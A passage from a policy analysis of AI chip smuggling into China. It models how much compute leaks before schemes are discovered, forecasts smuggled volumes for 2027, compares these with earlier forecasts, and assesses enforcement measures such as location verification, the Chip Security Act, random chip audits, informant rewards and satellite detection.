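| Growth rate k | Average leak before discovery | Average including a one-year response lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 H100e | 180,000 H100e |
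| 0.25 (28% a year) | 240,000 | 376,000 |
| 0.4 (49% a year) | 600,000 | 969,000 |
| 0.5 (65% a year) or more | no finite average | no finite average |

Once k reaches h, the few schemes that stay hidden for a long time grow large enough to leak more than all the others combined. With both rates at 0.5, half of the schemes leak less than 120,000 H100e before discovery, but one in ten leaks more than 1.08 million and one in a hundred more than 11.9 million. The average leak doesn't converge as more schemes are counted, because sooner or later a new one is large enough to shift it.

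No real scheme can grow forever, since buyers run out of money and sellers run out of chips. A time limit also makes the average leak finite. When k equals h, the average leak before discovery keeps rising with time, from 240,000 H100e over the first four years to 480,000 over eight.

Growth rates this high are plausible for chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a k of 0.92. A scheme that only kept pace with the market would therefore have a growth rate above the employee-fraud hazard rate of 0.69. The known cases look like what the formula predicts, since Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's list of allegations. As a share of world sales, however, such a scheme doesn't grow, and its average leak stays finite.

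The formula also assumes that a large scheme is as hard to find as a small one. Suppose instead that every H100e shipped carries the same small risk of discovery, say one in 120,000. The average leak before discovery is then 120,000 H100e however fast the scheme grows, because faster-growing schemes are caught sooner. Growth still increases the leak after discovery. With k = 0.5, the scheme would be shipping an average of 120,000 H100e a year when the authorities found it, and another 156,000 would leak during a one-year response lag. If large schemes are easier to find, a quick response is worth more than the first table suggests.

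The truth probably lies between these two models, because a smuggler can also grow by putting more servers in each shipment, which adds less risk than sending more shipments.

### What happens when smugglers start again

The formulas so far assume that a leak ends when its scheme does, but a buyer who loses a supplier will look for another, and a broker who escapes arrest can register a new company. If a scheme's lifetime is L = 1/h + d and the average gap before a replacement starts is G, then a series of schemes, each replacing the last, operates for a fraction L/(L + G) of the time.

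If each scheme lasts three years and its replacement starts six months later, a succession of schemes shipping 60,000 H100e a year while active delivers an average of about 51,400 a year. Halving the detection lag lowers this average by only 7 per cent, to 48,000, although it cuts the leak from a single scheme by a third. Lengthening the gap between schemes to two years, with detection unchanged, lowers the average by 30 per cent.

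How authorities stop a scheme therefore matters as much as how soon they stop it. Adding a shell company to a restricted list may produce a gap of only days or weeks before smuggling resumes. Arresting the people with contacts at a server maker probably produces a much longer gap, because such contacts are hard to replace. There are no published data on the length of the gap, which could be anywhere from days to years.

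### A forecast for 2027

The forecast covers chips physically smuggled into China during 2027. It multiplies the number of large operations that smugglers try to keep running, the throughput of each, and the fraction of time each is active. Smaller smugglers count as fractions of a large operation.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Throughput of each, H100e a year | 30,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
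| Hazard rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Response lag | 3 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| Gap before replacement | 18 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| Fraction of time active | 45% | 75% | 92% |
| **Smuggled in 2027, H100e** | **55,000** | **600,000** | **1.4 million** |
| The same in Blackwell chips | 22,000 | 240,000 | 550,000 |
| Share of world compute, end of 2027 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Share of compute inside China, end of 2027 | 2% | 17% | 32% |

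The central case starts from Epoch AI's estimate that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025. Eight operations would produce that total if each shipped at a rate of 80,000 H100e a year when active and was active three-quarters of the time. For 2027, the rate rises to 100,000 because Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, would make up nearly all the chips, up from about half in 2025. Each operation would therefore ship slightly fewer chips than in 2025. At the Supermicro case's price of about $18,000 per H100e, the central total would cost about $11 billion, more than four times Company-1's alleged purchases.

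The low case requires much better enforcement and fewer smugglers. In the high case, smuggling operations grow with the market and officials take an average of five years to notice them. Both cases are judgements, and the range between them is meant to contain the outcome about four times in five.

The forecast of world compute is a simple extrapolation from Epoch AI's total of 660,000 smuggled H100e. That was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the stock was about 22 million. If it grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will reach 55 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027. If it only doubles each year, it will reach 88 million at the end of 2027, and the central forecast of leaked compute will be 0.7 per cent of it.

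China's stock is harder to project. It was about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the forecast assumes 3 million at the end of 2027 before adding that year's smuggled chips. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the central estimate of the share would fall from 17 to 14 per cent.

Most of the historical evidence concerns the hazard rate, but the forecast depends less on it than on the other inputs. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 in the central case, so that detection takes five years instead of two, raises the 2027 total only from 600,000 to 686,000, because replacements would have filled most of the difference anyway. Halving the throughput halves the total. A good count of current shipments would therefore improve the forecast more than better dates for old cases would.

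The table excludes rented computing, which could add as much leakage as the table counts. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting 1.03 million H100e abroad, most of it lawful at the time. If a tenth of those rentals continued without a licence after the new rule's February 2027 deadline, they would add about 100,000 H100e of leakage, and if half did, about 515,000. Chinese companies that lose their rentals may also turn to smugglers, which is a reason to take the high case seriously.

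### Earlier forecasts

CNAS's working paper *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023) is old enough that its forecasts can be checked. Its guess for 2023 was that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands. Its forecast for later years was thousands to tens of thousands per year if buyers linked to China made a concerted effort. Its simulations ranged from hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands, and the top of that range was about 4 per cent of the AI chips that the world would produce in 2025.

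Estimates of smuggling since then are close to the top of the range. CNAS itself later estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100e for 2025 would be about 3.6 per cent of the roughly 13 million H100e sold worldwide that year. Both estimates would have to be several times too high for the true numbers to be in the "tens of thousands".

CNAS was right about the direction, and right that large orders through apparently legitimate buyers would be a main route. But it relied on a prediction that the chip market would grow by about 30 per cent a year. The market grew far faster, which left more chips to divert. CNAS also expected more formal, state-backed networks to divert the large numbers of chips, but the schemes in the court files were mostly commercial.

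Grunewald, by contrast, expected smugglers to bring in about 20,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a range of 2,000 to 100,000. The B300 is a Blackwell chip equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so his forecast is about 50,000 H100e, with a range of 5,000 to 250,000. The median is a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and close to the low case for 2027.

Smuggling could fall sharply in 2026, because the hold on Company-1 in August 2025 stopped the largest known flow. But Grunewald also forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents by all routes, 60 per cent of them in the form of about 480,000 licensed H200s. He later estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland. Demand for smuggled chips rose in 2025 while Washington was blocking the H20, and a shortage of H200s would probably have a similar effect. The smuggled total for 2026 is therefore more likely to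 be above his median than below it.

The third forecast concerns a deliberate effort by a government. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the research group AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, and each worries that the other has hidden chips beforehand. The group estimates that a competent Chinese diversion effort, starting a year before the deal and facing competent American enforcement, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for later detection. The scenario itself assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100e, out of a world total of 200 million.

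| Forecast | Period | Amount | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | each year after 2023, with a concerted effort | thousands to tens of thousands of chips | at most about 4% of 2025 production |
| Grunewald | 2026 | 50,000 H100e (5,000 to 250,000) | about 0.1% |
| AI Futures Project | one year before a deal | 1.5 million H100e | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Central case above | 2027 | 600,000 H100e (55,000 to 1.4 million) | 0.4% (0.04% to 1.0%) |

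The central case falls well inside the AI Futures Project's range, so commercial smuggling could already supply about as much computing power as the group expects from a state trying to hide its chips. But a state could also hide chips that it made or bought legally, which would not be leakage. It would have to keep its chips together and secret for years, while commercial smugglers spread theirs among many customers.

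Investigators also have little time to act if a state needs only a single year of preparation. At a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, a diversion effort has a 61 per cent chance of going undiscovered for its first year, and at a rate of 1 it still has a 37 per cent chance. Enforcement that works well over five years may therefore do little to stop a state that needs only one year.

### Which lag each measure would shorten

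| Measure | Lag | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | detection | Nvidia is requiring its tool for some foreign cloud companies, with no start date |
| Chip Security Act | detection, and possibly response | due to join the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| Random return requests | detection | proposed |
| Whistleblower rewards | detection | an American programme exists for securities fraud |
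| Satellite searches | detection of sites above about 10 megawatts | researchers have tested them |

None of these directly shortens the time between an official's first warning and the order that stops a shipment, which depends mostly on staff and political will. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and working with outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not close the resource gap.

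### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a challenge from a trusted server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the challenge must come from a chip no more than about 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Johor by adding delay, because that only makes it look farther from the server.

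Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location verification would cost under $1 million for the software on the chip and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have already demonstrated a basic version on the H100. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in but not the warehouse.

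Smugglers could attack the system by taking over one of the trusted servers or by using faster private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is. A bigger weakness is that the check works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Chips diverted from a warehouse never send a reply, and a buyer can blame a construction delay. Officials can still learn from a missing reply if they know when each chip should have come online. The non-working replica servers that Sun helped to stage in the Supermicro case might fool a visitor who reads serial numbers, but they could not sign a reply.

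Nvidia moved towards such checks on 30 November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in one recent worldwide count. As announced, the requirement does not cover a reseller or a shell company that claims to be building its own data centre.

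Nvidia has reportedly added two other conditions relevant to the Supermicro pattern. Faisal (2026) writes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information, that neoclouds must give Nvidia their customer lists before it allocates chips, and that Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. The second condition would make the construction excuse riskier to use. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published either rule.

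### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other China bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), his was the last approval needed to attach them. Congress had not voted on the package by that date, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law.

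The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, that it could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds two weeks later supports his account.

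The Chip Security Act's timetable is the main limit on how much it could reduce leakage in 2027. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. If the act becomes law in December 2026, the deadline will be December 2027, too late to affect much of that year's leakage. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years. An earlier draft allowed 180 days for the first step, and the department could act before the deadline.

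The act also lets the department choose the mechanism. The department could settle for "periodic" audits of the buyer's site, which Rehman criticises because a buyer who knows the date can prepare, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did.

One clause could also shorten the response lag. It gives the department a year to write a rule requiring reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. Because these reports would go straight to the government, company insiders could not quietly reverse them, as they allegedly reversed the first pause on shipments to Company-1.

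### Random checks and rewards for informants

A cheaper alternative to visiting data centres is to ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips at short notice. CNAS calculated that if S controlled chips are abroad, officials need ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − N/S) checks to have a probability p of noticing that N or more are missing. With a million chips abroad and 10,000 missing, a 90 per cent chance of noticing takes 229 checks, or about 460 a year to cover each six-month period. The rule of thumb is to check one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS estimated that up to 5,000 checks would cost roughly $11 million to $12 million.

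If officials check one chip in 2,000 each year, a scheme with 10,000 missing chips has an annual hazard rate of 5 and is discovered after about ten weeks on average. A scheme with 1,000 missing chips has a rate of 0.5 and lasts two years on average. The central-case operation, which ships 40,000 Blackwells a year, would last an average of three to four months before a request went unanswered. By then it would have leaked about 11,000 chips, or 28,000 H100e, compared with 200,000 H100e at the assumed hazard rate of 0.5.

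Those figures are an upper limit on what the method could achieve, since they assume a complete registry and no successful forgeries. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could move a serial number from one chip to another or send in a replica. The burden on honest owners would be small. In one study they cite, operators of A100 and H100 chips already replaced about nine in every 2,000 each year because of hardware failures, so replacing one more would hardly be noticeable. But the United States has no such registry, and the Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep one.

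Rewards for informants would help expose schemes that random checks miss. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests as a model the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Smuggling schemes involve warehouse workers, accountants and drivers who are rarely paid enough to justify the risk. If rewards raised the hazard rate of discovery from 0.5 to 0.8 a year, a scheme shipping 60,000 H100e a year would leak an average of 75,000 before discovery, down from 120,000. The size of that increase in the hazard rate is a guess. Informants inside China would also need protection, and Scher proposes asylum for them and their families.

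Faisal's summary of the three bills bound for the defence package mentions no reward programme.

### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites could find smuggled chips once they reach a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100e fits in a shipping container.

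In a test by Joshua Clymer that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one, though there were only four of those. Small sites are also hard to find in power records, because a one-megawatt load resembles that of many ordinary businesses. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape notice, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may detect more than these public methods can.

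The more basic problem for export controls is that satellite images can reveal a building but not which chips are inside. China has many lawful data centres with H20s and Huawei processors, and a smuggler's customer can put banned servers in one of them. At one kilowatt per H100e, the 600,000 in the central forecast would need about 600 megawatts. That could be split among 60 sites of 10 megawatts each, at the edge of detection, or 600 sites of 1 megawatt each, well below it.

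Satellites are more useful at the declared destination. A 100-megawatt data centre is easy to see, so officials who compared large orders with images of the declared sites could spot a missing one within weeks of the delivery date, without waiting for permission to visit.
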